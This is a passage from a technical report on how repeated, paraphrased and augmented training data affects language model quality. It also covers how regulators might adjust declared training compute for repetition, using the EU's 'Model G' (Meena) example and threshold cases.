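The gains were also modest when Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a stronger model with 8 billion parameters to write the paraphrases. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating this text with well-chosen settings gave a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, about the same as using 1.48 times as much original text. The improvement appeared to level off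 at that point.

Based on the average length of a paraphrase, the 32 versions contained about 3.7 billion tokens. They improved the model as much as another 96 million tokens of original text would have, so each paraphrased token was equivalent, on average, to less than 0.03 original tokens. If all the paraphrases counted as unique, the developer could declare 3.9 billion unique tokens for a model no better than one trained on 296 million original tokens.

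The gain also depended on how the same paraphrases were arranged. It rose from 1.48 to 1.64 when Kim and colleagues joined all versions of a document into one long text instead of shuffling them. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each original document gave a gain of 1.80 with fewer added tokens.

### When synthetic text beats web text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* seems to contradict these low values. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third paraphrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, so by that measure a paraphrased token was worth more than a fresh one.

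Kim and colleagues had a small, fixed amount of original text, while Kang and colleagues compared paraphrases with plentiful but unfiltered web text. Kang and colleagues also measured loss on other sources, including Wikipedia, and one of their two paraphrasing styles imitated Wikipedia. Part of the gain therefore probably came from improving poor text rather than adding information. Training on paraphrases alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on invented textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. Synthetic text also became less favourable as the models grew.

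*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that rewriting web text into structured teaching formats works better than simply paraphrasing it. Mixtures with 10 to 90 percent synthetic text all beat the baseline, and those with 60 to 80 percent did best. The original web text was still needed for common-sense reasoning and varied language.

A synthetic token can also contain information that the source document doesn't, because the model that generated it learned from other data. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain all of their gain, but they didn't train the generating model from scratch to test that claim. The amount of original text a developer holds therefore doesn't strictly limit what its model can learn from synthetic text.

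### The same text in different tokens

Even an exact copy can look new if a program compares tokens instead of text. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way each time, but it can be set to vary the split at random, so "training" might become "train" and "ing" in one epoch and "tr" and "aining" in the next.

Chai and Xiong tested this by training models with 45 million parameters on web text. Random splitting changed the loss as follows, compared with normal tokens.

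| Epochs | Change in loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Randomly varying how text is split into tokens does harm when there is little repetition and helps when there is a lot, probably because it makes the text harder to memorise. It adds no new text, so unique tokens should be counted by comparing the text itself and using one fixed tokenizer. Random splitting also produces more tokens from the same text, which raises both the number of tokens processed and the compute.

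### Whether "unique" can be declared

Developers can define U well enough at the exact-copy and near-copy levels. The definition has to state the unit compared, the similarity threshold, the tokenizer, and whether they searched for copies within each source or across the whole training set. Two developers who apply the same rule to the same text should then get nearly the same number, because the randomness in MinHash mainly affects pairs close to the threshold. Unless they state the rule, the figures for FineWeb could differ by a factor of nine.

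A developer can use different rules for counting unique tokens and for choosing training data. If keeping copies of a text from different snapshots gives better results, the developer can keep them and still count the text only once.

Paraphrases and other synthetic text need a separate count. A synthetic token can contribute almost nothing to training, or more than a token of web text, so including these tokens in U would make the total uninterpretable. A count of distinct meanings isn't ready to be declared, because it depends on the embedding model and the similarity threshold. If the gradient results hold at larger scale, the number that matters for training also depends on the capability of the model being trained.

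## Can training methods raise the value of repeated data?

Two developers can follow the same counting rules, declare the same parameters (N), unique tokens (U) and epochs (R), and still produce models of different quality. Gao, Luo and colleagues trained several models with about 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens (*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, 2025). Each run took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. With the usual settings, the model averaged 46.8 percent on six language tasks. Stronger weight decay raised the average to 50.0 percent, and dropout in some layers raised it to 51.3 percent.

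### How weight decay limits memorising

At each training step, an optimiser with weight decay changes a parameter θ like this:

θ ← θ − η·u − η·λ·θ

Here u is the adjustment calculated from the current batch of text, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The last term moves every parameter towards zero by a fraction ηλ of its value.

Common patterns, such as grammar, appear in nearly every batch, so training keeps restoring the parameter values that encode them. It restores the values needed to reproduce one particular passage only when that passage recurs, once per epoch. Those values shrink in between, and strong weight decay makes them shrink faster. With a learning rate of η = 0.003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, a parameter that receives no other adjustment loses half its value in about 2,300 steps. With λ = 1.6, it takes about 144 steps.

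### What 200 million tokens can teach

The higher value comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group that later tested paraphrases. The researchers asked how good a model can become with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the held-out loss eventually rose with more epochs or more parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they had tuned the epochs and learning rate for each size. The best loss with this recipe was about 3.75.

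When they tuned weight decay as well, larger models were always better. The best value was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for 600 million and 1.4 billion. The best number of epochs fell from 16 for the two smaller sizes to 8 for the two larger ones. The losses followed this law, with N in billions:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues got below this limit with ensembles, averaging the outputs of several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough. Large ensembles did best when each member trained for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, although this made the members overfit more.

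The researchers express each gain as the amount of data the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by 200 million tokens.

| Method | Result | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | measured | 2.09-fold |
| Tuned weight decay, one infinitely large model | extrapolated | 2.29-fold |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters | measured | 3.75-fold |
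| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | extrapolated | 5.17-fold |

The 5.17-fold saving depends on two extrapolations, first to infinitely many models of each size and then to models of infinite size. The 3.75-fold figure is more reliable. Both figures are savings relative to a recipe that also repeats its data, so neither is a number of effective tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and, based on results at four dataset sizes, expect the saving to persist at larger sizes.

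An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of this compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size as one member on a mixture of the generated and original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained without distillation. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over that single model.

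Distillation makes a verifier's job harder. The final model has the same number of parameters (300 million) and original tokens (200 million) as the model with a loss of 3.57, but a declaration that covers only the final training run would leave out the compute for the eight teachers.

### Strong weight decay has a price

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P, the constant in their overfitting penalty, by about 70 percent. The same reduction in their FineWeb constant would lower the estimated penalty for the ten-pass model from 0.10 to about 0.03. That is less than the 0.048 gain from nine passes over fresh text, so the repetition would help instead of doing harm. Weight decay can therefore determine whether repetition is worthwhile, but it appears in none of the declared figures.

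However, strong weight decay raised the loss of single-epoch models at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that it would become worthwhile at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and then trained models with and without it. At 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the models in both settings had 350 million parameters and trained for 6 epochs, and strong weight decay lowered perplexity only slightly, from 23.4 to 22.9. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the reduction was much larger, from 23.1 to 20.3.

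The best weight decay rose with compute and fell with the amount of unique text. Developers who repeat their data many times therefore have the most reason to depart from the usual settings, and a discount for repeated data measured at those settings probably understates how good their models are.

### Why averaging models helps late in training

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, offer an explanation for the success of ensembles. They split the expected error of K averaged models into two parts:

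error = S + V/K

S is the error shared by models trained on the same data. V is the part that comes from random differences between the models, and averaging reduces it. In the theory, S stays bounded during long training while V grows with the square root of training time.

Suppose S stays at 1.0 while V grows from 0.1 to 0.4. A single model's error rises from 1.1 to 1.4, but the error of four averaged models rises only from 1.025 to 1.1. An ensemble can therefore often train for more epochs before it is best to stop. How many more depends on the data, and in one of the cases Yang and colleagues analyse, the best stopping time levels off as more models are added.

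The exact results apply to a simplified linear model with as many parameters as training examples and no noise in the correct answers. Experiments with language models are consistent with them. On 10 to 100 million tokens of FineWeb, single models reached their lowest loss after 9 to 14 epochs. Four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide that used the same compute.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble with less compute than training every member from scratch would take. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during a run and saved a copy of the model at each low point. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned from the outputs of the one before it. They then used a small set of held-out text to choose the weights for averaging the copies.

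With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, this method needed about 56 epochs to match the loss that an ordinary ensemble reached after 256. After 256 epochs, its loss was 3.003, compared with 3.048 for the ordinary ensemble. Continuing to 960 epochs lowered its loss only to 2.987.

The epochs in these comparisons are totals over all models. The ordinary ensemble had eight models trained for 32 epochs each, while the new method used two runs of 128 epochs. A developer could describe the ordinary ensemble's training as either 32 or 256 epochs, and a discount formula would give very different results for the two figures.

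### Diffusion models can use many more epochs

A diffusion language model trains on texts with a random share of their tokens hidden, and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the model rarely gets exactly the same prediction task twice.

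Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model trained for 50 epochs and reached a loss of 3.71, while the best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and reached 3.55. They found an effective-token constant of about 500 for diffusion models (494 in one fit), compared with about 31 for their ordinary models. The table shows what these constants imply for the effective share of tokens processed.

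| Epochs | Ordinary models, constant of 15 (2023 study) | Ordinary models, constant of 31 | Diffusion models, constant of 494 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 78% | 88% | 99% |
| 40 | 37% | 58% | 96% |
| 100 | 16% | 31% | 91% |

Each percentage compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model. A diffusion model with a high percentage can still be worse than an ordinary model, because diffusion models learn more slowly. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to match ordinary models in single-epoch training.

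In these experiments, the compute at which diffusion models overtake ordinary ones grew as U^2.174, where U is the number of unique tokens. The fitted formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million unique tokens and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 1 trillion. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but it is nearly 800 times the compute of the ten-pass model, so a developer planning a run like that one would probably still prefer an ordinary model.

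Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, training models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, including repeats. A diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens. But they estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training compute as ordinary ones to reach their full potential. Diffusion models also eventually overfit, and they do so earlier when they are larger or have less unique text.

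### Is it the objective or the masking?

Ni and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's advantage to its training objective, which teaches it to predict tokens in any order, and to the extra compute and the variety of masked texts. When they hid 10 percent of the input tokens from an ordinary model, it improved but remained well behind the diffusion model, and hiding much more made it worse.

Prabhudesai and colleagues got no improvement from hiding tokens, but they came close to the diffusion result by training an ordinary model on 16 different token orders. They concluded that the benefit comes from varying the order.

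Gao and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They kept the ordinary next-token objective but hid a random share of the input tokens, drawn anew for each text, as in diffusion training. The resulting model nearly matched a full diffusion model in held-out loss and average score (48.0 and 48.1 percent), so the masking seems to account for nearly all of the gain in their setting. Ni and colleagues hid a fixed share in each run, which may be why their masked models did worse. In Gao and colleagues' runs, too, a masking ratio of 0.1 was too low to prevent overfitting.

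Ordinary models with stronger weight decay or dropout beat the diffusion model in the same study, which suggests that earlier comparisons had used poorly regularized ordinary models. Xu and colleagues tested this directly with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

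The diffusion losses are upper bounds, so the small difference in the right-hand column doesn't show that the ordinary model is better. But the advantage of diffusion has disappeared, as it did at two other model sizes. Masking still helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to an ordinary model with strong weight decay. It lowered the loss by 0.006 for their smallest model and 0.03 for their largest, and they estimate that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

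Other kinds of random variation also work. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its lowest loss was 4.015, after 16 epochs. Masking 15 percent of the input lowered this to 3.910, as did training on half of the texts in reverse order. Replacing 15 percent of the tokens with random ones lowered it further, to 3.841 after 28 epochs.

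The evidence favours Gao and colleagues' view that most of the gain doesn't require the diffusion objective. The evidence is weaker for very long training, because Ni and colleagues' diffusion model was still improving after 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens.

### Repetition can win in fine-tuning

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) did this with long worked solutions written by other models. They trained for 51,200 updates in every run, using one example per update, and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy in percent on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

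| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B, 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the test. The gains stopped once the models had memorised nearly all the training text. The smallest model's accuracy peaked at 8 passes and then fell steeply.

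Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished about 24 percent of its answers after one epoch and about 89 percent after 32, and unfinished answers count as wrong. Dividing accuracy by these shares suggests that about 72 percent of finished answers were correct after one epoch and 44 percent after 32, though the questions it finished after one epoch were probably easier. These figures provide no evidence that repetition improved the model's reasoning.

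Two other results suggest that fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities that the models already had. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, and accuracy rose while the loss on held-out solutions got worse. Ni and colleagues saw something similar in pre-training, where some ordinary models kept improving on benchmarks after their held-out loss had begun to rise. A discount based on loss can therefore undervalue repeated data even when it predicts the loss correctly.

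Kim and colleagues tested a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which a developer continues pre-training on specialised text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text raised the model's average score on three mathematics tests only from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6 percent, while a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. The comparison favours the ensemble, because its members used smaller batches than the model trained on the full data. Smaller batches alone had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Strong weight decay didn't help at this stage.

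### Reused prompts and new answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more probable. When the same problem comes up again, the model has changed and writes new answers, so most of the text it learns from is new even though the prompt is repeated.

This makes prompts much more reusable than pre-training text. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They kept the total number of problems processed fixed and reduced the number of distinct problems. Using each problem up to 25 times didn't significantly worsen results on held-out problems, but using each one 100 times led to clear overfitting.

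Reusing the generated answers is riskier. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) covers a related method, on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on answers the weaker one has written. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.8 on average when it used 15 batches of new answers once each. Using every batch four times lowered the score to 48.5. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, scored 38.9 with four uses of 17 batches, slightly better than with one use of 67 new batches (38.5), and in less than half the time.

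An epoch over prompts is a different quantity from an epoch over text. If a developer reported 25 epochs of reinforcement learning and a verifier looked up 25 epochs in a table made for pre-training, the result would be meaningless.

### The limits of a fixed discount table

If a regulator used a simple rule, such as counting ten epochs as 78 percent of the tokens processed, the rule would be based on one kind of model trained with one set of methods. A developer short of text has good reason to use better methods, so the rule would tend to underestimate the models of the most skilled developers. It would also go out of date as methods improve.

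In pre-training, a verifier can get a rough upper estimate of the data's value by counting every token as fresh, because these methods mainly reduce the harm from repetition. Counting only one pass over the unique text gives a less reliable lower estimate, since badly regularized training on repeated data can do worse than a single pass. In fine-tuning, even the upper estimate fails, because repeated examples can work better than the same number of fresh ones.

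Fine-tuning also uses too few tokens to noticeably change the totals. Kopiczko and colleagues used no examples longer than 10,000 tokens, so 51,200 updates involved at most about 512 million tokens. That would add at most about 0.005 percent to the ten-pass model's 10 trillion. To account for repetition in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a verifier therefore needs separate figures for each phase.

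## How wrong is a capability estimate that ignores repetition?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of extreme repetition, in which an unnamed language model, "Model G", has 2.6 billion parameters and made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. The Commission counts this as about 10 trillion training tokens and estimates its training compute as 6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This puts Model G above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for treating a text-generating model as general-purpose.

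This figure is a correct count of operations but is probably far too high as a sign of capability. The 2023 formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives Model G about 1 trillion effective tokens, a tenth of the number used in the calculation.

### From declared figures to equivalent compute

A verifier who has N, D and U can calculate how much compute a run on fresh data would have needed for the same result. The table uses the 2023 constants, 15 for repeated tokens and 5.3 for excess parameters.

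| Step | Formula | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | R = D/U | 164 |
| Effective tokens | D′ = U + 15U · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15)) | 0.98 trillion |
| Best single-pass model size | U_N = 0.051 · U | 3.1 billion |
| Effective parameters | N′ = N if N is at most U_N; otherwise U_N + 5.3U_N · (1 − e^(−(N/U_N − 1)/5.3)) | 2.6 billion |
| Predicted loss | L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353 | 2.204 |
| Fresh tokens for the same loss | U_eq = (1488/(L − 1.87 − 521/N^0.353))^(1/0.353) | 0.98 trillion |
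| Fresh-data-equivalent compute | C_eq = 6 · N · U_eq | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP |

In the last two steps, the verifier keeps the model at its real size and calculates how much fresh text it would have needed. Model G is small enough for its text that the parameter discount doesn't apply, so U_eq equals D′. For a model that is too large for its text, U_eq is lower. Dividing C_eq by the declared compute gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is 0.1 for Model G. If a law gives the excess loss directly, the verifier adds it to the loss predicted for fresh data and skips to the last two steps.

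A tenfold difference in tokens produces a much smaller difference in loss. The formula predicts a loss of 2.349 for Model G after one pass, 2.204 after 164 passes, and 2.156 if all 10 trillion tokens had been fresh. Repetition therefore gave three quarters of the improvement that fresh text would have brought.

Model G's size, unique tokens and epochs are each within the range of the 2023 experiments, but it processed 11 times as many tokens as the longest of those runs. The formula also can't represent any harm from overfitting. The law that Qin and colleagues fitted to models of at most 600 million parameters gives Model G only about 190 billion effective tokens.

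### The chatbot behind Model G

The figures match those of Meena, a Google chatbot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens of social media conversations, or about 10 trillion tokens "including repeated ones". The researchers noticed that the model could overfit even this much text, so they added dropout of 0.1.

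The 164 epochs follow from 30 days of training at slightly over 4 million tokens per second, but another figure in their paper implies far fewer. The paper gives 738,000 training steps for the best model, which at about 4 million tokens per step would be only 3 trillion tokens, or some 50 epochs. Model G's compute would then be about 5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold even without any discount. The number of effective tokens would fall only from 0.98 to 0.94 trillion, because by the 2023 formula the later passes added almost nothing.

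The natural comparison for Meena is Model F in the same guidelines, which has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens using 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission does not give the model's real name or number of epochs, so there are no test results to compare with Meena's.

*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) compares Meena with a chatbot of similar size, 2.7 billion parameters, that was trained with much less compute. That chatbot made fewer than two passes over a collection of Reddit discussions. It processed roughly 260 billion tokens, counting the earlier messages in each conversation, which is less than 3 percent of Meena's reported total. Before any fine-tuning, human judges preferred its conversations to Meena's by 53 to 47 percent and found it more human by 56 to 44, but neither difference was statistically significant. After fine-tuning on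 curated conversations, they preferred it by 75 to 25 and found it more human by 65 to 35.

One would expect this if most of Meena's passes added little, but it is weak evidence. The two chatbots learned from different text and chose their replies in different ways. When the researchers removed a rule that forced the fine-tuned chatbot to write longer replies, its 75 to 25 win became a tie.

### A modern model at 1, 4, 16 and 40 epochs

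Few developers today would train for 164 epochs. A more realistic case is a model with 400 billion parameters that processes 40 trillion tokens (100 per parameter), which takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer declares the same compute whatever the number of epochs. The next table applies three laws to this case and shows loss increases relative to a run on 40 trillion fresh tokens.

| | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 40 epochs |
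|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 40 trillion | 10 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 1 trillion |
| **2023 formula:** effective share of tokens | 100% | 93% | 66% | 37% |
| Loss increase per token | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Equivalent compute, FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| **Chai and Xiong:** excess loss, bits per byte | 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| The same per token, at four bytes per token | 0 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
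| **Qin and colleagues:** effective share of tokens | 100% | 31% | 9% | 4% |
| Loss increase per token | 0 | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Equivalent compute, FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |

Under the 2023 formula, the equivalent compute is 54 percent of the declared compute at 16 epochs and 21 percent at 40. It falls faster than the effective share of tokens because 400 billion parameters are too many for 2.5 trillion or 1 trillion unique tokens. This extra reduction is the least certain part of the calculation, since Lovelace and colleagues traced most of the formula's discount for excess parameters to errors in the underlying scaling law. Without this reduction, the equivalent compute would be 66 and 37 percent of the declared compute.

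At four epochs, the laws' predictions differ much more in tokens than in loss. Qin and colleagues' law discards more than two thirds of the tokens and the 2023 formula only 7 percent, yet both predict a loss less than 1 percent higher than they do for fresh text, because the loss curve is very flat for a model this large trained on this much text. Near the fresh run, an error of 0.001 in the predicted loss changes the equivalent compute by about 12 percent, and none of these laws is nearly that accurate at this scale.

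At 16 and 40 epochs, the two formulas also disagree about loss. Chai and Xiong's excess loss of 0.14 per token at 16 epochs is about 25 times the 2023 figure. It is also larger than the benefit of about 0.04 that the 2023 law predicts from replacing 2.5 trillion fresh tokens with 40 trillion. Together, the formulas imply that 16 passes leave the model worse than a single pass over the same text would. The same is true, narrowly, of eight passes over 5 trillion tokens. That is hard to reconcile with Chai and Xiong's own half-value rule, by which repeated tokens are still worth half as much as fresh ones after about eight epochs at 100 tokens per parameter. In their small models, more fresh text would still have improved performance a lot. It is unknown whether the harm from repetition shrinks along with that benefit in a very large model, because nobody has published such runs.

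These estimates extrapolate all three laws far beyond the model sizes they were fitted to. The 400-billion-parameter model is 46 times larger than the largest model in the 2023 study, nearly 700 times larger than the largest behind Qin and colleagues' law, and 1,100 times larger than the largest in Chai and Xiong's main grid. That grid also stops at 16 epochs, so the 0.38 at 40 epochs is an extrapolation in both model size and number of epochs. The four-epoch results are usable as a range, but the 40-epoch results mainly show that none of the laws predicts repetition on this scale to be harmless.

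### What a difference in loss means for test results

A verifier wants to know what the model can do. Loss is a reasonable guide to this if models with the same loss perform equally well, however they reached it. Qin and colleagues tested this with models of up to 600 million parameters, trained on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. When they plotted average accuracy on five language tasks against held-out loss, all three kinds of run fell on a single curve. Models this small get most mathematics, coding and trivia questions wrong, so for those they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, with the same result. A verifier can therefore use one conversion from loss to performance for both repeated and fresh data, at least up to that size.

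Adiwardana and colleagues found similar evidence in human ratings of their chatbot, Meena. Judges rated whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Across versions of the chatbot, perplexity explained 93 percent of the variation in the combined score. The versions differed in size, architecture and training length, but all were trained on the same dataset.

A model with lower loss is not always more capable. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter one, but judges preferred talking to the smaller model 56 percent of the time. Ni and colleagues found that training runs that repeat their data many times can keep improving on benchmarks after their held-out loss has begun to rise. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the tests people care about depend on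 only part of that ability.

How much a small difference matters also depends on the benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using this formula:

score = σ(α · (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With α = 1, an increase of 0.55 in capability raises a score of 50 percent to 63 percent, but a score of 95 percent only to 97 percent. If a benchmark is too easy or too hard for the model, its score would change little even if repetition had a large effect on capability.

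The same scale allows a rough translation of the 400-billion-parameter case. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units per year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute of the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold per year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 per year. Together, that is a 10- to 30-fold increase per year in what the compute can achieve. If this increase accounts for all of the 0.55 units, and capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the 2023 formula implies these losses:

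| Epochs | Capability lost | Points lost from a 50 percent score, with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01–0.02 | less than 1 |
| 16 | 0.10–0.15 | 2–4 |
| 40 | 0.26–0.38 | 6–9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.14 units above its predecessor o3 on this scale, so the loss from sixteen epochs of repetition would be about as large as the difference between those two models. The estimate is crude, because models also improved through later training phases and longer reasoning during use. If those account for part of the 0.55 units, the loss from repetition is smaller.

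### Compared with a year of better training methods

A scaling law fitted in one year underestimates the capability of models trained with the better methods of later years. Ignoring repetition leads to an overestimate, so the two errors partly cancel. The next table shows how many months or years of efficiency gains would offset each overestimate, using both ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

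| Case | Declared compute divided by equivalent compute | At 6-fold gains per year | At 2-fold gains per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs, 2023 formula | 1.08 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 16 epochs, 2023 formula | 1.9 | 4 months | 11 months |
| 40 epochs, 2023 formula | 4.9 | 11 months | 2.3 years |
| 4 epochs, Qin and colleagues | 3.2 | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 16 epochs, Qin and colleagues | 11 | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
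| Model G, 2023 formula | 10 | 1.3 years | 3.4 years |

According to the 2023 formula, training for up to 16 epochs distorts the estimate less than one year of progress does. A verifier who used a 2022 scaling law without adjustment in 2026 would be wrong by a factor of 16 to 1,300 from efficiency gains alone.

The yearly rate at which required compute declines is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher figure on the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. It averages the results with subjective weights, so its figure is better read as a high estimate than as a measurement. *Measuring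 the dark energy of AI progress* finds only about 1.6-fold per year when the amount of data and the model size stay fixed.

Part of the disagreement is about scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023, a period for which earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, and further experiments suggest most of the rest appears only with large amounts of compute. A yearly rate measured on one size of model therefore doesn't carry over to another, and neither do the discounts for repetition.

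Ignoring repetition may be the more important error to fix, even though it is smaller than the error from ignoring efficiency. Better methods tend to spread between developers, and a verifier can estimate their effect by testing other models, whereas repetition is particular to one training run. If two rivals use equally good methods and declare equal compute, the efficiency error largely cancels out when the two are compared, but a difference in epochs remains. Epoch AI suggests that most of the efficiency gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, the quality of the unique tokens matters more than their number, and a verifier who knows only the number still lacks the more important information.

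Assuming the wrong ratio of tokens to parameters causes a smaller error than ignoring 16 epochs of repetition. A verifier who knew only the 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed 20 tokens per parameter would infer a model with about 890 billion parameters, trained on about 18 trillion tokens. The loss predicted by the 2023 law would then be 0.0026 too low, which is about half the effect of 16 epochs and four times the effect of four.

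### When repetition changes the verdict

A legal threshold that counts operations treats those spent on repeated tokens the same as any others, so repetition can matter only to someone who uses the threshold as a proxy for capability. A simple first check, which needs no discount formula, is to divide the declared compute by the number of epochs to get the compute of the first pass alone. If that exceeds the threshold, the model belongs above it however little the repeats added, provided they did no harm.

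The 400-billion-parameter model's declared compute is 9.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first pass alone exceeds the threshold if training ran for up to nine epochs. The equivalent compute, which includes the value of the repeats, falls below the threshold at about 14 epochs by Qin and colleagues' law and at about 65 by the 2023 formula. If Chai and Xiong's excess loss is added to the 2023 law, it falls below at about eight epochs, while the first pass alone is still above the threshold, because repetition makes the model worse under that combination. A developer who watched the held-out loss would probably have stopped before then.

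A model just above a threshold is much more sensitive to repetition. With 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no excess parameters, it would fall below 10²⁵ at about eight epochs by the 2023 formula, and by the first-pass check even two epochs leave its position uncertain. Model G is in a similar position, since it exceeds the 10²³ threshold by only 50% and its first pass took less than 10²¹ FLOP. This matters little in practice, however, because the European Commission used Model G as one of eight examples in setting the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines allow for models that exceed 10²³ FLOP without being general-purpose.

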